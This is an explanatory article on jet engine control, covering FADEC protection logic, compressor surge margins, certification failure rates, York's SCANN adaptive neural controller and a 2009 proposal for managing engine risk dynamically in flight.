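# Dynamic risk management for intelligent control of aircraft engines

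## How a jet engine is controlled and what can go wrong

Dynamic risk management is a proposal from safety engineering for aircraft engines whose control software learns or adapts. Currently, before an engine enters service, its makers work out which behaviour could lead to an accident and build in limits to prevent it. Dynamic risk management would continue that work in flight. The control system would estimate the current risk, predict how it will develop, and reduce it by changing what the controller is allowed to do. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues at the universities of York and Oxford developed the idea for jet engines in 2009 in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*. They focused on adaptive controllers, whose parameters or rules change during operation. Other researchers have built learned controllers, which do not change after training.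 Either kind would take over part of a job that conventional software already does, with protections that engineers have refined for decades.

### Air, fuel and thrust

Most large airliners fly on twin-spool turbofans, engines with two rotating assemblies whose shafts run one inside the other. The fan at the front sends most of its air through a duct around the core and out of the back. The rest enters the core, where a low-pressure compressor and then a high-pressure compressor squeeze it. Fuel burns in this compressed air in the combustor, and the hot gas drives two turbines on its way to the nozzle. The first turbine turns the high-pressure compressor, and the second turns the low-pressure compressor and the fan. Garg (2013), in *Aircraft Turbine Engine Control Research at NASA Glenn Research Center*, attributes most of the thrust to the air that bypasses the core. On large engines such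 as those of the Boeing 747, the fan supplies up to three-quarters of the thrust, according to *Airplane Turbofan Engine Operation and Malfunctions*, a training text for flight crews.

The engine has two shafts because it compresses air in many stages, which don't all work best at the same speed. Each stage, a ring of spinning blades followed by a ring of fixed ones, shrinks the air's volume by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2.5. The engine needs a factor of 10 to 15, so designers stack ten or more stages in a line. The air is so much hotter and denser by the last stages that their blades work best at a higher speed than the front ones, so the rear stages get their own shaft, with no gears connecting it to the fan shaft. Engineers call the speed of the fan shaft N1, or fan speed, and the speed of the other shaft N2, or core speed.

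The fuel pump always delivers more fuel than the engine needs. A metering valve sends the required amount to the spray nozzles in the combustor and returns the rest to the pump. The control system regulates the engine mainly by adjusting how far this valve opens. It also moves a bleed valve, which relieves pressure behind the low-pressure compressor, and adjustable vanes in the front stages of the high-pressure compressor, but both usually follow a preset schedule.

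### From the throttle to the fuel valve

A computer called the FADEC (full-authority digital engine control) positions the valve. "Full authority" means that neither the pilot nor a mechanical backup can override its commands. Garg explains that early digital controls had either a pilot override or a mechanical backup to protect the engine from surge, a violent breakdown of the airflow. A modern FADEC has two channels, so a fault in one need not disable the engine. It typically uses six or seven sensors, which measure the two shaft speeds, an exhaust temperature, and pressures and temperatures at two or three points along the air path. The software has to keep the engine safe wherever and whenever the pilot moves the throttle.

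None of those sensors measures thrust, and there is no practical way to measure it in flight. The FADEC instead controls a quantity that tracks thrust, such as fan speed or the engine pressure ratio (EPR), which is the pressure behind the last turbine divided by the pressure at the inlet. Both vary with the amount of air passing through the engine, as thrust does. Core speed would be a poorer choice because only the air passing through the core depends on it.

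Csank, May and colleagues (2010), in *Control Design for a Generic Commercial Aircraft Engine*, describe the whole chain for C-MAPSS40k, NASA's simulation of a turbofan with 40,000 pounds of thrust. Their controller resembles those on commercial engines. It first looks up the throttle position in a table that gives the EPR or fan speed to aim for at the current flight condition. The designers filled in this table by adjusting the fuel flow of the simulated engine until it gave the thrust they wanted, then noting the EPR and fan speed at that point. The controller subtracts the measured value from the target to get an error *e*, and computes a fuel flow *u* from it:

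u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt

The first term responds to the present error, and the second accumulates past error, so a small shortfall that persists eventually increases the fuel flow. The two constants, or gains, vary with altitude and Mach number because the engine responds differently in thin, cold air than on a hot runway. The calculation repeats every 0.015 seconds.

This arrangement holds thrust steady only as long as the table matches the engine. In *Runtime Assurance Protection for Advanced Turbofan Engine Control*, Schierman, Neal and colleagues describe a newer NASA controller that estimates thrust and controls the estimate directly. It can keep thrust closer to its target over the engine's life than control through EPR or fan speed can. But its software is more complicated, and they assume that current methods could not fully certify it.

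### Surge

A compressor blade is a small wing and can stall like one. When enough blades stall, the compressor can no longer hold back the high-pressure air behind it, and that air bursts forward out of the inlet, which is called a surge. The crew hears a bang louder than any sound the engine has made before, and flames may appear at both ends. Birds, ice, internal wear, or internal damage can cause a surge.

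Some surges correct themselves within a fraction of a second. In the training text's example, EPR falls from its take-off value to 1.05 in 0.2 seconds, while fan speed drops 16 per cent in that time and another 15 per cent in the next 0.3 seconds. Other surges repeat until the pilot pulls the throttle back, and some engines do not recover at all. A single surge rarely wrecks an engine, but sustained surging overheats the turbine because the combustor gets too much fuel for the air that reaches it, and repeated violent surges can break compressor blades. Crews have also mistaken the bang of a surge for a bomb or a burst tyre and abandoned take-offs at speeds too high to stop safely, and some of these cases were fatal.

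How close a compressor is to surging depends on two quantities, the pressure ratio across it and the flow of air through it. For each flow there is a pressure ratio at which the airflow breaks down, and these points together form the surge line. Engineers define a working line some distance below it and design the controls to keep the engine there. The distance is the surge margin, which Schierman and colleagues compute with a formula from the Society of Automotive Engineers:

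SM = 100 × (surge pressure ratio − operating pressure ratio) / operating pressure ratio

Both ratios must refer to the same corrected mass flow, which is the mass of air passing per second, converted to its equivalent on a standard day at sea level. Suppose a compressor raises the pressure 20-fold and would surge, at that flow, at a ratio of 23. Its margin is 100 × (23 − 20) / 20, or 15 per cent, which is above the 11 per cent minimum that Schierman and colleagues used in their take-off simulations. If wear lowers the surge line to 22 and nothing else changes, the margin falls to 10 per cent, which is below that minimum.

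Surge margin cannot be measured directly in flight. Sensors can measure the pressures, but the airflow has to be calculated, and the surge pressure ratio occurs only in a state that the engine must avoid. Engineers know the surge line in advance for a compressor in a given condition, but it shifts with wear, the gap between blade tips and casing, and heat passing into the blades, and it differs from one engine to the next. Kobayashi, Simon and Litt therefore use a Kalman filter to estimate surge margin, which they call stall margin, together with thrust. An onboard model of the engine predicts the sensor readings, and the filter uses the difference between predicted and actual readings to correct the model. The corrected model then supplies the values that cannot be measured. Any error in the model that does not show up in the sensor readings carries over into the estimate.

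The standard controller of C-MAPSS40k does not use such an estimate. Surge is mostly a risk during rapid acceleration, when extra fuel raises the pressure in the combustor before the compressor is turning fast enough to push more air into it. The controller therefore limits how fast the core may accelerate, and this protection depends on how well the designers chose the limit.

### How the protection logic picks a fuel flow

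The acceleration limit is one of seven that Schierman and colleagues list for the simulated engine. These limits make up the engine protection logic, which sits between the throttle controller and the fuel valve. The settings below come mostly from Csank and colleagues.

| Quantity | Bound | Purpose | Setting in C-MAPSS40k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | Upper | Structural: burst discs, broken blades | 110% of the highest speed in normal operation |
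| Core speed | Upper | Structural: burst discs, broken blades | 110% of the highest speed in normal operation |
| Combustor inlet pressure | Upper | Structural: combustor casing | Highest pressure in the flight envelope |
| Exhaust temperature | Upper | Structural: heat damage | No separate limiter in the 2010 design |
| Core acceleration | Upper | Compressor surge | A schedule against core speed, tuned on a fully worn engine |
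| Combustor inlet pressure | Lower | Stable running at flight idle | Varies with altitude and with air drawn off for the cabin and other systems |
| Fuel flow divided by combustor inlet pressure | Lower | Combustor blow-out | Varies with altitude |

The sources disagree about the last two rows. Schierman and colleagues say that the pressure limit prevents blow-out, in which the flame goes out for lack of fuel, and that the ratio limit holds flight idle. Csank and colleagues, who designed the controller, say the reverse, as in the table. They are probably right, because Garg also links a lower limit on the ratio of fuel to pressure with blow-out.

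Each upper limiter computes the fuel flow that would bring its quantity exactly to the limit, and each lower limiter computes the least flow that keeps its quantity from falling too far. The logic first takes the smallest value among the throttle controller's request and the upper limiters' flows. It then sends the valve the largest of that value and the two lower limiters' flows.

In an example with invented figures, the pilot pushes the throttle forward for take-off and the throttle controller requests 1.9 kilograms of fuel per second. The limiters for fan speed, core speed, combustor pressure and exhaust temperature would allow 2.3, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.0, but the acceleration limiter allows only 1.2. The first step selects the smallest of these six values, 1.2. The second step raises the result if it is below either of the lower limits, which are 0.2 (pressure) and 0.3 (ratio). It is above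 both, so the engine gets 1.2. A little later the pilot pulls the throttle right back and the request falls to 0.1. This is below all the upper limits, so the first step leaves it unchanged. The second step raises it to 0.3, which is enough fuel to keep the flame alight.

The order of the steps, chosen when the engine is designed, determines which limit takes priority if two conflict. The comparison with the lower limits comes last, so the fuel flow needed to prevent blow-out would override an upper limit that required less fuel. Garg describes a variant in which the core-speed limit comes after the lower limit on fuel and would therefore override it.

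Only one of the engine's controllers determines the fuel flow at a given moment, but the others keep accumulating error in their integral terms because the quantities they regulate are far from their targets. A limiter that had been idle for a minute could then take over with a very large stored value. To prevent this, Csank and colleagues feed back to each controller the difference between the flow it requested and the flow the valve actually received, which keeps the stored value down. The same care is necessary wherever one controller hands over to another in flight.

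Protection logic engages routinely. A quick push on the throttle usually activates the acceleration limiter, and the engine then responds more slowly than the pilot asked. Certification rules require an engine to go from no more than 15 per cent of take-off thrust to 95 per cent within 5 seconds. The simulated engine took 4.07 seconds, but Schierman and colleagues still thought the acceleration limiter too conservative and later retuned it.

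### Risk, assurance levels and accepted failure rates

The British military safety standard that Kurd and colleagues use defines risk as the probability or frequency of an accident combined with its consequence. A system counts as safe when its makers have shown that the risk is acceptably low. A surge in one engine just after take-off might be as probable as one at cruising altitude, but it carries more risk because the crew has far less time and height to deal with it.

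The guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reflects both halves of the definition. Under the FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014), the electronic control of a turbine engine should cause no more than one loss of thrust control per 100,000 engine flight hours. On an aeroplane's engine the term covers three kinds of event:

- the control system can no longer vary thrust between idle and 90 per cent of the maximum rating;
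- a fault makes thrust oscillate too widely, with swings of less than 10 per cent of take-off thrust normally acceptable if they affect one engine;
- the control system can no longer govern the engine well enough to meet the rules on operability.

A twin-engined airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year accumulates 6,000 engine hours, so at the maximum permitted rate it would lose thrust control about once every 17 years. A shaft spinning out of control is more dangerous because a disc may burst. The FAA's figure for an uncontrolled overspeed combined with failure of the overspeed protection is less than one in 100 million hours, a thousandth of the rate for loss of thrust control. These figures are guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another rate for loss of thrust control if it can justify it.

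The chance of both engines losing thrust control in the same hour would be one in ten billion if their faults were independent. But both engines normally run the same program, so an error in it is present in both. The FAA therefore assumes that an error in engine-control software could remove all thrust from the aircraft.

Nobody can give a credible failure rate for a programming error, as they can for a cracked solder joint, so regulators control the development process instead. The industry standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets design assurance levels that match the rigour of design and verification to the harm an error could do. Level A is for software whose errors could be catastrophic, while Levels B and C cover hazardous and major effects. Turbine engine controls normally need Level A. The FAA concedes that a manufacturer may be unable to establish with certainty that its software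 contains no errors, and accepts as sufficient the use of an approved method suited to how critical the software is. It has not required the FADEC's two channels to run different programs where the software meets Level A. This approach relies heavily on checks that engineers complete before the engine flies, which makes it awkward for software that keeps changing afterwards.

### Limits fixed in advance

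The limits in the protection logic are also set before the flight, and each depends on assumptions about the engine and what the aircraft needs from it. For example, Csank and colleagues adjusted the acceleration schedule in simulation until even a fully worn engine kept an acceptable surge margin. A new engine has more margin but must follow the same schedule, so it accelerates more slowly than it safely could. For ordinary wear, giving up some performance is reasonable because the schedule protects the engine throughout its expected life.

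Damage can take an engine outside the range its designers allowed for. Kurd and colleagues give the example of turbine blades that suddenly wear or overheat in flight, when maintenance is impossible. A limit chosen for a healthy or normally worn engine may then be too loose. They argue that a controller that adapts within fixed bounds does not solve this, because the bounds may no longer be valid.

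In an emergency, the limits may instead be too tight. A crew trying to avoid a collision may need thrust more than an undamaged engine. *Enhanced Engine Performance During Emergency Operation Using a Model-Based Engine Control Architecture*, another study on the C-MAPSS40k simulation, examines this case. Relaxing normally conservative limits can improve the aircraft's chance of survival but increases the risk of engine failure. A control system that made this decision by itself would have to weigh the danger to the engine against the danger to the aircraft within seconds, using only estimates of thrust and surge margin.

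## York's neural controller with fixed safety bounds

Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly knew the weakness of fixed bounds from developing the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN) at the University of York in the years before 2009. SCANN is an adaptive controller that keeps learning after approval, but only within bounds that engineers derive beforehand from a hazard analysis.

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples. In an ordinary network the behaviour is spread over all these numbers, so an engineer cannot find the ones responsible for the output at, say, 80 per cent speed. Testing measures the overall error on a sample of cases, which does not rule out a dangerous output in another case. Kurd and Kelly pointed out in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that industry used networks in safety-critical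 systems only to give advice, because it lacked a convincing safety argument. They proposed four criteria for a network with more responsibility. It should compute the intended function, or at least a safe part of it. It should remain predictable while it learns, without losing correct behaviour it already had. It should tolerate faulty inputs, and it should never produce a hazardous output. Engineers could make the safety argument easier by forbidding learning after deployment, but they would lose much of the benefit of using a network.

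### A schedule made of rules

SCANN is a neural network that engineers can read as a list of rules. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2004) adapted it from the fuzzy self-organising map in *Exploiting Safety Constraints in Fuzzy Self-organising Maps for Safety Critical Applications*. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) tested it on a simulation of the Rolls-Royce Spey, a twin-spool engine. The defence company QinetiQ supplied the simulation. SCANN replaced the schedule for the inlet guide vanes, and the fuel controller stayed the same. The vanes turn the incoming air so that it meets the compressor's rotating blades at an angle that keeps them from stalling.

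The conventional schedule depends only on core speed, given as a percentage. It holds the vanes at 32° below 78 per cent and at 10° above 91 per cent, and follows a straight line in between. SCANN expresses the same relation in rules such as "if core speed is low, set the vanes to 32°". "Low" is a fuzzy set, a range of speeds to which a particular speed can belong to some degree. The degree rises from 0 at one edge of the range to 1 at a peak and falls back to 0 at the other edge. The output of a rule is either a constant or a straight line:

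angle = a₀ + a₁ · core speed

Where two ranges overlap, both rules apply. Kurd and Kelly used a transition curve that starts at one rule's output at one edge of the overlap, ends at the other rule's output at the opposite edge, and must stay within limits on how the angle may change. A standard fuzzy controller would instead average the two outputs, weighted by degree of membership. If a speed belongs 0.25 to "high", whose rule gives 14°, and 0.75 to "very high", whose rule gives 10°, the average is 11°.

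The network learns in two ways, which Kurd and colleagues later called self-tuning and self-generation. Self-tuning changes the numbers in existing rules. It first fixes the speed ranges and adjusts the outputs in small steps that reduce the error, then fixes the outputs and adjusts the edges of the ranges. Self-generation adds a new rule, along with the neurons and connections that represent it.

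During development, both kinds of learning ran without bounds because the initial rules might be unsafe and need large corrections. Kurd and Kelly started with two rules, for low and very high speed, and trained the network on 91 samples of the conventional schedule. Training added two more rules, for medium and high speed. They capped the total at four so that people could still interpret the result.

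### From hazards to bounds

Kurd and Kelly found the bounds with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply a list of guide words to a quantity and work out the consequences. They asked what would happen if the vane angle or its rate of change were more or less than intended, absent, or reversed. Nearly every deviation would cause a stall, a surge or overheated turbine blades, and too large an angle could also make a shaft overspeed. They then did the same for each rule and wrote the remedies as numbers.

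| Rule | Core speeds it may cover | Permitted vane angle | Permitted change as speed rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.9–77% | 25.3–32° | None |
| Medium | 70–83% | 17–30° | Falls by 1–2° per percentage point |
| High | 80–91% | 9.87–20° | Falls by 1–2° per percentage point |
| Very high | 88–115.1% | 9.87–15° | None |

The figures are only examples, since the engine model contains deliberate inaccuracies. At 84 per cent speed, the conventional schedule would break the "high" rule, because it sets about 22° and the rule allows no more than 20°.

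Kurd and colleagues describe such constraints as functional safety barriers, which permit an action only when defined preconditions hold. Together they are meant to exclude these failures:

- an angle too large or too small for the current speed, through the limits on each rule's output and speed range;
- omission, where the controller gives no angle for a valid speed, because the rules must cover the whole range and each must overlap a neighbour;
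- commission, where it gives an angle for a speed outside the valid range, because no rule may apply there;
- a change in the wrong direction, because the angle may only fall or stay constant as speed rises;
- a change that is too fast or too slow, including a sudden jump between two rules, through limits on the slope of each rule and of the transition curves.

The original engine model had a simpler safeguard, which limited the vane angle to between 0° and 40°. These limits would let a learning controller set 12° at 60 per cent speed, less than half the smallest angle that the "low" rule permits. Kurd and Kelly therefore considered it unacceptable to use one pair of limits for the whole schedule.

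The second round of hazard analysis, after training, showed that the network did not yet meet the new bounds. Its "high" rule, for instance, covered speeds from 75 to 92 per cent when only 80 to 91 was allowed. Kurd and Kelly trained the network further until no violations remained.

### An update that passes and one that fails

Once the controller is in service, every change has to pass a check before it takes effect. The learning algorithm makes a temporary copy of the rules, adjusts the copy, and compares it with the bounds. If the copy complies, it replaces the working rules. If not, the algorithm discards it but keeps the training sample to try again later, when it is learning in smaller steps. The version of self-generation in the 2005 study similarly rejects any new rule that would break a constraint.

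Take the "low" rule, with its real bounds of 25.3° and 32° but an invented starting angle of 31°. A training sample at 60 per cent speed calls for 28°. No other rule applies at that speed. With a learning rate of 0.5, the algorithm moves the angle half of the way to the target:

31 + 0.5 × (28 − 31) = 29.5°

This is within the bounds, so if the transition to the "medium" rule also passes its checks, 29.5° becomes the new setting. The next sample comes from a faulty source and calls for 10°:

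29.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 29.5) = 19.75°

The result is below 25.3°, so the algorithm rejects the update and the vanes stay at 29.5°. If it tries the same sample again after the learning rate has fallen to 0.1, the new angle is 27.55°, which passes. The check can therefore accept bad data, but it limits the harm because no number of bad samples can push this rule below 25.3°.

The protection covers bad training samples but not a bad speed reading. Kurd and Kelly put input constraints outside SCANN's scope and claimed a safe output only if the input is free of hazards. If a sensor showed 95 per cent when the core was turning at 70 per cent, the controller would choose an angle that is within the bounds for 95 per cent but wrong for the engine's actual speed.

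### The 2005 engine study

Kurd and Kelly trained the controller on four sets of 91 samples and then ran the engine model through a large acceleration followed by a large deceleration. The first set followed the conventional schedule, and the second followed one they had tuned by hand for more thrust. The third consisted of hazardous data that violated every safety requirement. The fourth was also hazardous, and they made the learning rate for it so large that learning never settled.

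| Quantity | Requirement | Conventional schedule | Tuned for thrust | Hazardous data | Hazardous data, unstable learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 6.96% | 5.19% | 7.39% | 5.17% |
| Low-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 10.51% | 9.48% |
| Turbine blade temperature | At most 1,713 °C | 1,558 °C | 1,559 °C | 1,544 °C | 1,559 °C |
| Core speed | At most 101% | 100.5% | 100.5% | 100.6% | 100.5% |
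| Fan speed | At most 101% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 89.29% | 91.9% |

The engine met all five requirements in every case. The temperatures are hard to interpret because Kurd and Kelly also plotted blade temperature after the first and fourth training runs on a scale that ends at 950 °C.

Average thrust rose 6 per cent with the tuned schedule, from 20.1 to 21.3 kilonewtons. Kurd and Kelly found the better angles by hand and the network learned to reproduce them, so a fixed table with the same angles would presumably have produced the same thrust. They suggested that a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, could supply the target angles instead. Someone would still have to decide what the algorithm should optimise, and raising thrust tends to make the blades hotter.

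The two runs with hazardous data are better evidence for the design. Since the algorithm checks each change before adopting it, the vane angle should stay within bounds whatever the data. The engine's safety also depends on whether the bounds are right, and the evidence for them was a simulated manoeuvre on one engine model.

The engine in the published comparison with the safety requirements was also free of degradation, although Kurd and Kelly gave degradation as a main reason for wanting a controller that learns. The study therefore shows that SCANN can learn a new schedule within its bounds, but not that it can compensate for wear or that the bounds remain adequate as an engine wears.

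### Two limits that Kurd and Kelly later acknowledged

SCANN can adapt only within the single operating context its designers had in mind, so unexpected damage can invalidate its bounds, as Kurd and colleagues acknowledged in 2009.

This might take very little change. The tuned schedule had a high-pressure surge margin of 5.19 per cent, against a minimum of 5. If the margin follows the formula that Schierman and colleagues use, the compressor would surge at 1.0519 times its operating pressure ratio. Damage that lowered the surge line by 0.2 per cent would reduce the margin to 4.98 per cent. The vane angle would still be within its bounds, and the algorithm would find no violation because it checks the rules, not the surge margin.

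Kurd and Kelly proposed logging rejected updates as a possible warning, because a long run of rejections suggests either poor training data or demands on the controller that have become hazardous. If the network learned from the measured positions of the vanes, for example, a failing actuator would produce repeated updates outside the bounds. Maintenance staff could use that information, but the bounds would stay the same. The 2009 framework added the ability to change them in flight.

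The other limit concerns controllers with several inputs. Kurd and colleagues consider it impractical for safety engineers to work out such bounds for them. In 2005 Kurd and Kelly had said that finding the safety requirements was the only major challenge in their method, and was no different from the same task for conventional software. The vane schedule was a favourable case, with one input, one output and a certified controller to start from. With more inputs, the method needs a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets. A controller that used core speed, altitude, Mach number and inlet temperature, with four sets for each, would have 4⁴ = 256 rules, and engineers would have to analyse the hazards of each one.

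They also cannot analyse each adaptive controller separately. The vanes, fuel flow and nozzle all affect the same pressures, temperatures and shaft speeds, so a vane angle that is safe with one fuel schedule may be unsafe after the fuel controller also adapts.

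## York's 2009 framework for managing risk in flight

To overcome both limits, Kurd and Kelly proposed recalculating the safety bounds during the flight, for all the controllers together. John McDermid, Radu Calinescu and Marta Kwiatkowska joined them in this work, and the team presented it at a conference in Hamburg in September 2009. They described a concept but did not build the complete system. Their only result is an illustration from a computer model of the Rolls-Royce Spey.

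The framework follows a British standard that divides risk management into six activities: identifying hazards, then analysing, estimating, evaluating, reducing and accepting the risk. Engineers would still identify the hazards before the engine entered service, but the control system would do the rest in flight, including deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Three layers

The structure comes from a 2007 model of self-managing software by Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee. The bottom layer, component control, contains the adaptive controllers. These could be three SCANN networks, one each for the guide vanes, fuel flow and exhaust nozzle. This layer runs the engine and reports each controller's current rules, health and any faults.

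The change management layer sits above it and stores and carries out the current plan. A plan consists of a safety policy, which sets out what the controllers must achieve and why, and a solution, the set of controller rules meant to achieve it. This layer also monitors the engine and its surroundings for changes, and requests a new plan when the assumptions behind the current one no longer hold.

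The top layer, goal management, makes the plans. One of its programs, the safety policy generator, works out which risks matter most and what to do about them. Another, the component solution generator, searches for controller rules that satisfy the policy.

All three layers run continuously in the observe, orient, decide and act cycle known from military doctrine. For an engine, the system collects sensor readings and the controllers' reports (observe), estimates the current risk and predicts how it will develop (orient), chooses a policy and a solution (decide), and hands control to the new rules (act).

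Kurd and colleagues would build SCANN's protections against missing outputs and sudden jumps into each controller as fixed bounds, because these protections apply in any situation. The framework would change limits such as the minimum surge margin, because their right values depend on the operating context (the engine's condition, the flight situation and the aim of the mission).

### Normal and relaxed objectives

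Kurd and colleagues illustrate the change with an aircraft that needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. They list one set of objectives for expected conditions and part of another set for the emergency.

| Quantity | Expected conditions | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure surge margin | At least 6.6% | At least 1% |
| High-pressure surge margin | At least 6.6% | At least 1% |
| Turbine blade temperature | At most 813 °C (probably an error) | At most 1,730 °C |
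| Rate of change of blade temperature | At most 1,320 degrees per second | Left open |
| Jet pipe temperature | At most 833 °C | Left open |
| Shaft speeds | At most 101% | Left open |

A limit of 813 °C for the turbine blades would be lower than the limit for the exhaust gas behind them, and 917 degrees below the relaxed limit. The figure probably comes from earlier work on the same engine. Chipperfield, Bica and Fleming (2002), in *Fuzzy Scheduling Control of a Gas Turbine Aero-Engine*, used the same 6.6 per cent and 833 °C but a blade limit of 1,540 °C. This equals 1,813 kelvin, so someone may have dropped the first digit and written °C instead of kelvin. If 1,540 °C is right, the emergency raises the blade limit by 190 degrees. Kurd and Kelly themselves allowed 1,713 °C in their 2005 study, only 17 degrees below the relaxed limit.

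The relaxed surge margin is also uncertain. It is 1 per cent in the list of objectives, but the worked example of a safety policy requires only that it exceed 0.5 per cent. Kurd and colleagues do not explain the difference, and both numbers are best read as illustrations.

Chipperfield and colleagues based their goals, including the normal margin of 6.6 per cent, on the performance of the engine's existing controller, because they wanted a replacement that did at least as well. The margin is therefore a benchmark for good control during a large acceleration. Nobody derived it as the smallest safe margin, so it is hard to tell how much safety an engine loses by going below it.

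### From an approaching aircraft to a safety policy

The policy generator works down through a hierarchy of goals. In the example, the mission-level goal changes from "no threat" to "avoid collision risk". The aircraft-level goal, which might have been to minimise fuel consumption over the next hour, changes to producing as much thrust as possible immediately. The engine's objectives then change to allow smaller surge margins. Finally, the generator assigns the work to controllers healthy enough to do it, in this case those for the guide vanes and the fuel flow.

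The same objective can concern performance at one moment and safety at the next. Raising the fuel flow is usually a way to fly faster, but it also heats the turbine blades and reduces the surge margin. When a collision is imminent, raising it becomes a safety objective. In the example, the generator might rate the collision as a high risk and worn turbine blades as a medium one, and set its priorities accordingly.

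The generator needs a store of cause-and-effect relations to get from one level to the next, for example that more fuel gives more thrust and that a higher core speed makes the blades hotter. Engineers would compile this store and the hierarchy of goals from safety analyses before certification. If a goal is missing or a relation is wrong, the generator could produce a policy that fails to reduce the risk or increases it.

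The generator also needs information about the other aircraft. A conventional FADEC has no sensors that can detect another aircraft, so the warning would have to come from other onboard systems or the crew.

### Searching from a stored scenario

Given the policy, the component solution generator searches for suitable rules. Kurd and colleagues considered a method already applied to a small turbojet, in which a neural network recognises the situation and selects a ready-made controller. They thought this method was too rigid because the real situation may fall between the stored ones.

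They preferred a multi-objective genetic algorithm, which tests each candidate controller on an engine model. Chipperfield and colleagues had used one to design fuzzy schedules for the Spey's fuel, nozzle and vanes, with 33 fuzzy sets, 18 rules and ten scaling factors in total. Their search ran at the design stage, when an engineer could study the trade-offs as they emerged and reset the goals or their priorities. In flight, the policy generator would have to do this.

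The search would cover all the controllers at once, because separate searches could produce rules that conflict.

A genetic algorithm that starts from random candidates may take a long time, so the framework would give it a better starting point. If the situation is developing as predicted, the search starts from the rules already in use. If the situation changes abruptly, such as when another aircraft appears, the search starts from the most similar scenario in a stored catalogue. If nothing in the catalogue is close, it starts from a default schedule.

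Engineers would fill the catalogue in advance with conditions that are unexpected in service but foreseeable in a safety analysis, such as badly overheated blades. The system would add solutions it found in flight. These would have passed the system's own check, but no engineer would have reviewed them before the system used them as the starting point for another search.

### Choosing between imperfect solutions

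Usually no single candidate is best in every respect. A candidate is Pareto-efficient, or non-dominated, if no other candidate improves on it in one objective without being worse in another. The figures for the five candidates below are invented.

| Candidate | Thrust | Smaller of the two surge margins | Blade temperature now | Blade temperature predicted in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rules in use) | 56 kN | 6.8% | 1,500 °C | 1,510 °C |
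| B | 58 kN | 1.8% | 1,640 °C | 1,690 °C |
| C | 59 kN | 2.1% | 1,620 °C | 1,670 °C |
| D | 61 kN | 0.8% | 1,690 °C | 1,725 °C |
| E | 62 kN | 0.7% | 1,710 °C | 1,745 °C |

C gives more thrust than B with a larger surge margin and cooler blades, so B is ruled out. The other four are Pareto-efficient, since each gain in thrust reduces the surge margin and makes the blades hotter. Kurd and colleagues want the final plan to come from this group, because any other plan would leave avoidable risk.

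To choose within the group, the system needs priorities. It could add up how far each candidate falls short of each goal, giving every shortfall *d* a weight *w*, and minimise the total:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

With this method, a large enough improvement in fuel consumption can make up for a loss of safety, depending on the weights. Kurd and colleagues saw more promise in lexicographic goal programming, which sorts the goals into levels. The program first gets as close as it can to the goals at the top level. It uses each lower level only to break ties between candidates at the levels above, so no saving in fuel could outweigh a safety goal placed above it.

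A strict order has its own drawback, because lower-ranked goals have almost no influence when engineers phrase the top goal as "as much as possible" rather than as a target. One goal in the worked policy is maximum thrust. If that ranks first and low blade temperature second, E is chosen over D because it gives 1 kN more, although its blades are hotter and its surge margin is smaller. If the top goal were "at least 59 kN", then C, D and E would all meet it, and C would be chosen because its blades are the coolest of the three.

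### Accepting a candidate and handing over

A program called the dynamic safety discriminator tests candidate rules before they reach the engine. It uses the engine model and the safety policy to predict whether the rules will keep the risk acceptable both now and later. It also signals when the search should stop.

Suppose the policy requires a surge margin above 0.5 per cent and a blade temperature of at most 1,730 °C for the next 10 seconds. E meets both limits at first, but the model predicts that its blade temperature will reach 1,745 °C, so the discriminator rejects it. D passes and becomes the new solution. If the policy instead required the 1 per cent margin from the list of objectives, D would fail too, and the engine would get C, which provides 2 kN less thrust.

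Kurd and colleagues illustrated this step with a version of the Spey model that can simulate worn parts and faulty actuators. They plotted which controller solutions the discriminator would accept or reject given current and predicted risks. They do not report how long the predictions took or how accurate they were.

The accepted rules must replace the old ones while the engine is running. If the old rules put the vanes at 29° and the new ones call for 24° at the same speed, switching directly would make the actuator's command jump. Opening the nozzle too fast could likewise damage the hardware. Kurd and colleagues therefore add smoothing functions that limit how fast each output can change. During the transition, the engine runs on intermediate settings that belong to neither set of rules, so the discriminator would need to check those as well.

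Once the other aircraft has passed, the mission goal returns to "no threat" and maximum fuel flow again matters only for performance. The policy generator would presumably restore the normal margins through another search, check and handover.

### How long a plan stays valid

Every plan rests on a prediction, and predictions expire. Kurd and colleagues call the period for which a plan holds its "life". If the blades are near their temperature limit and the engine is working hard, the model might predict that they will fail after a time *t*. The policy is then valid for at most *t*, and everything that follows has to fit into it:

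time to search + time to check + time to hand over + time needed at full thrust < t

In a hypothetical example, the blades would last 40 seconds, the search and check take 12 seconds, and the handover takes 3. The aircraft then has 25 seconds of extra thrust. If finding and checking a better solution took 30 seconds, only 7 seconds would remain.

The engine also keeps changing while the system computes. In an example from Kurd and colleagues, the system searches for a way to slow a shaft that is turning too fast, but the blades overheat before the search ends, so the solution no longer addresses the main problem. A system that responded only to the present state could keep observing and orienting without ever acting. Prediction lets the system plan for the state the engine will be in when the new rules take effect. The change management layer tracks each plan's lifetime and triggers replanning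 if events differ from the prediction.

### Dependence on the engine model

The policy generator, the search and the discriminator all rely on a high-fidelity model of the engine. Kurd and colleagues recognise that even tiny changes in an engine can make a model much less accurate, so they propose monitors and machine-learning modules that keep adjusting the model to match the engine's behaviour.

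The relaxed margins leave little room for error. If wear had lowered the surge line by half a per cent and the model did not reflect this, a margin of 0.5 per cent would be gone, while a margin of 6.6 per cent would shrink only to about 6.1. A surge would be especially harmful in a near-collision, because it could take away the thrust that the system had reduced the margin to gain.

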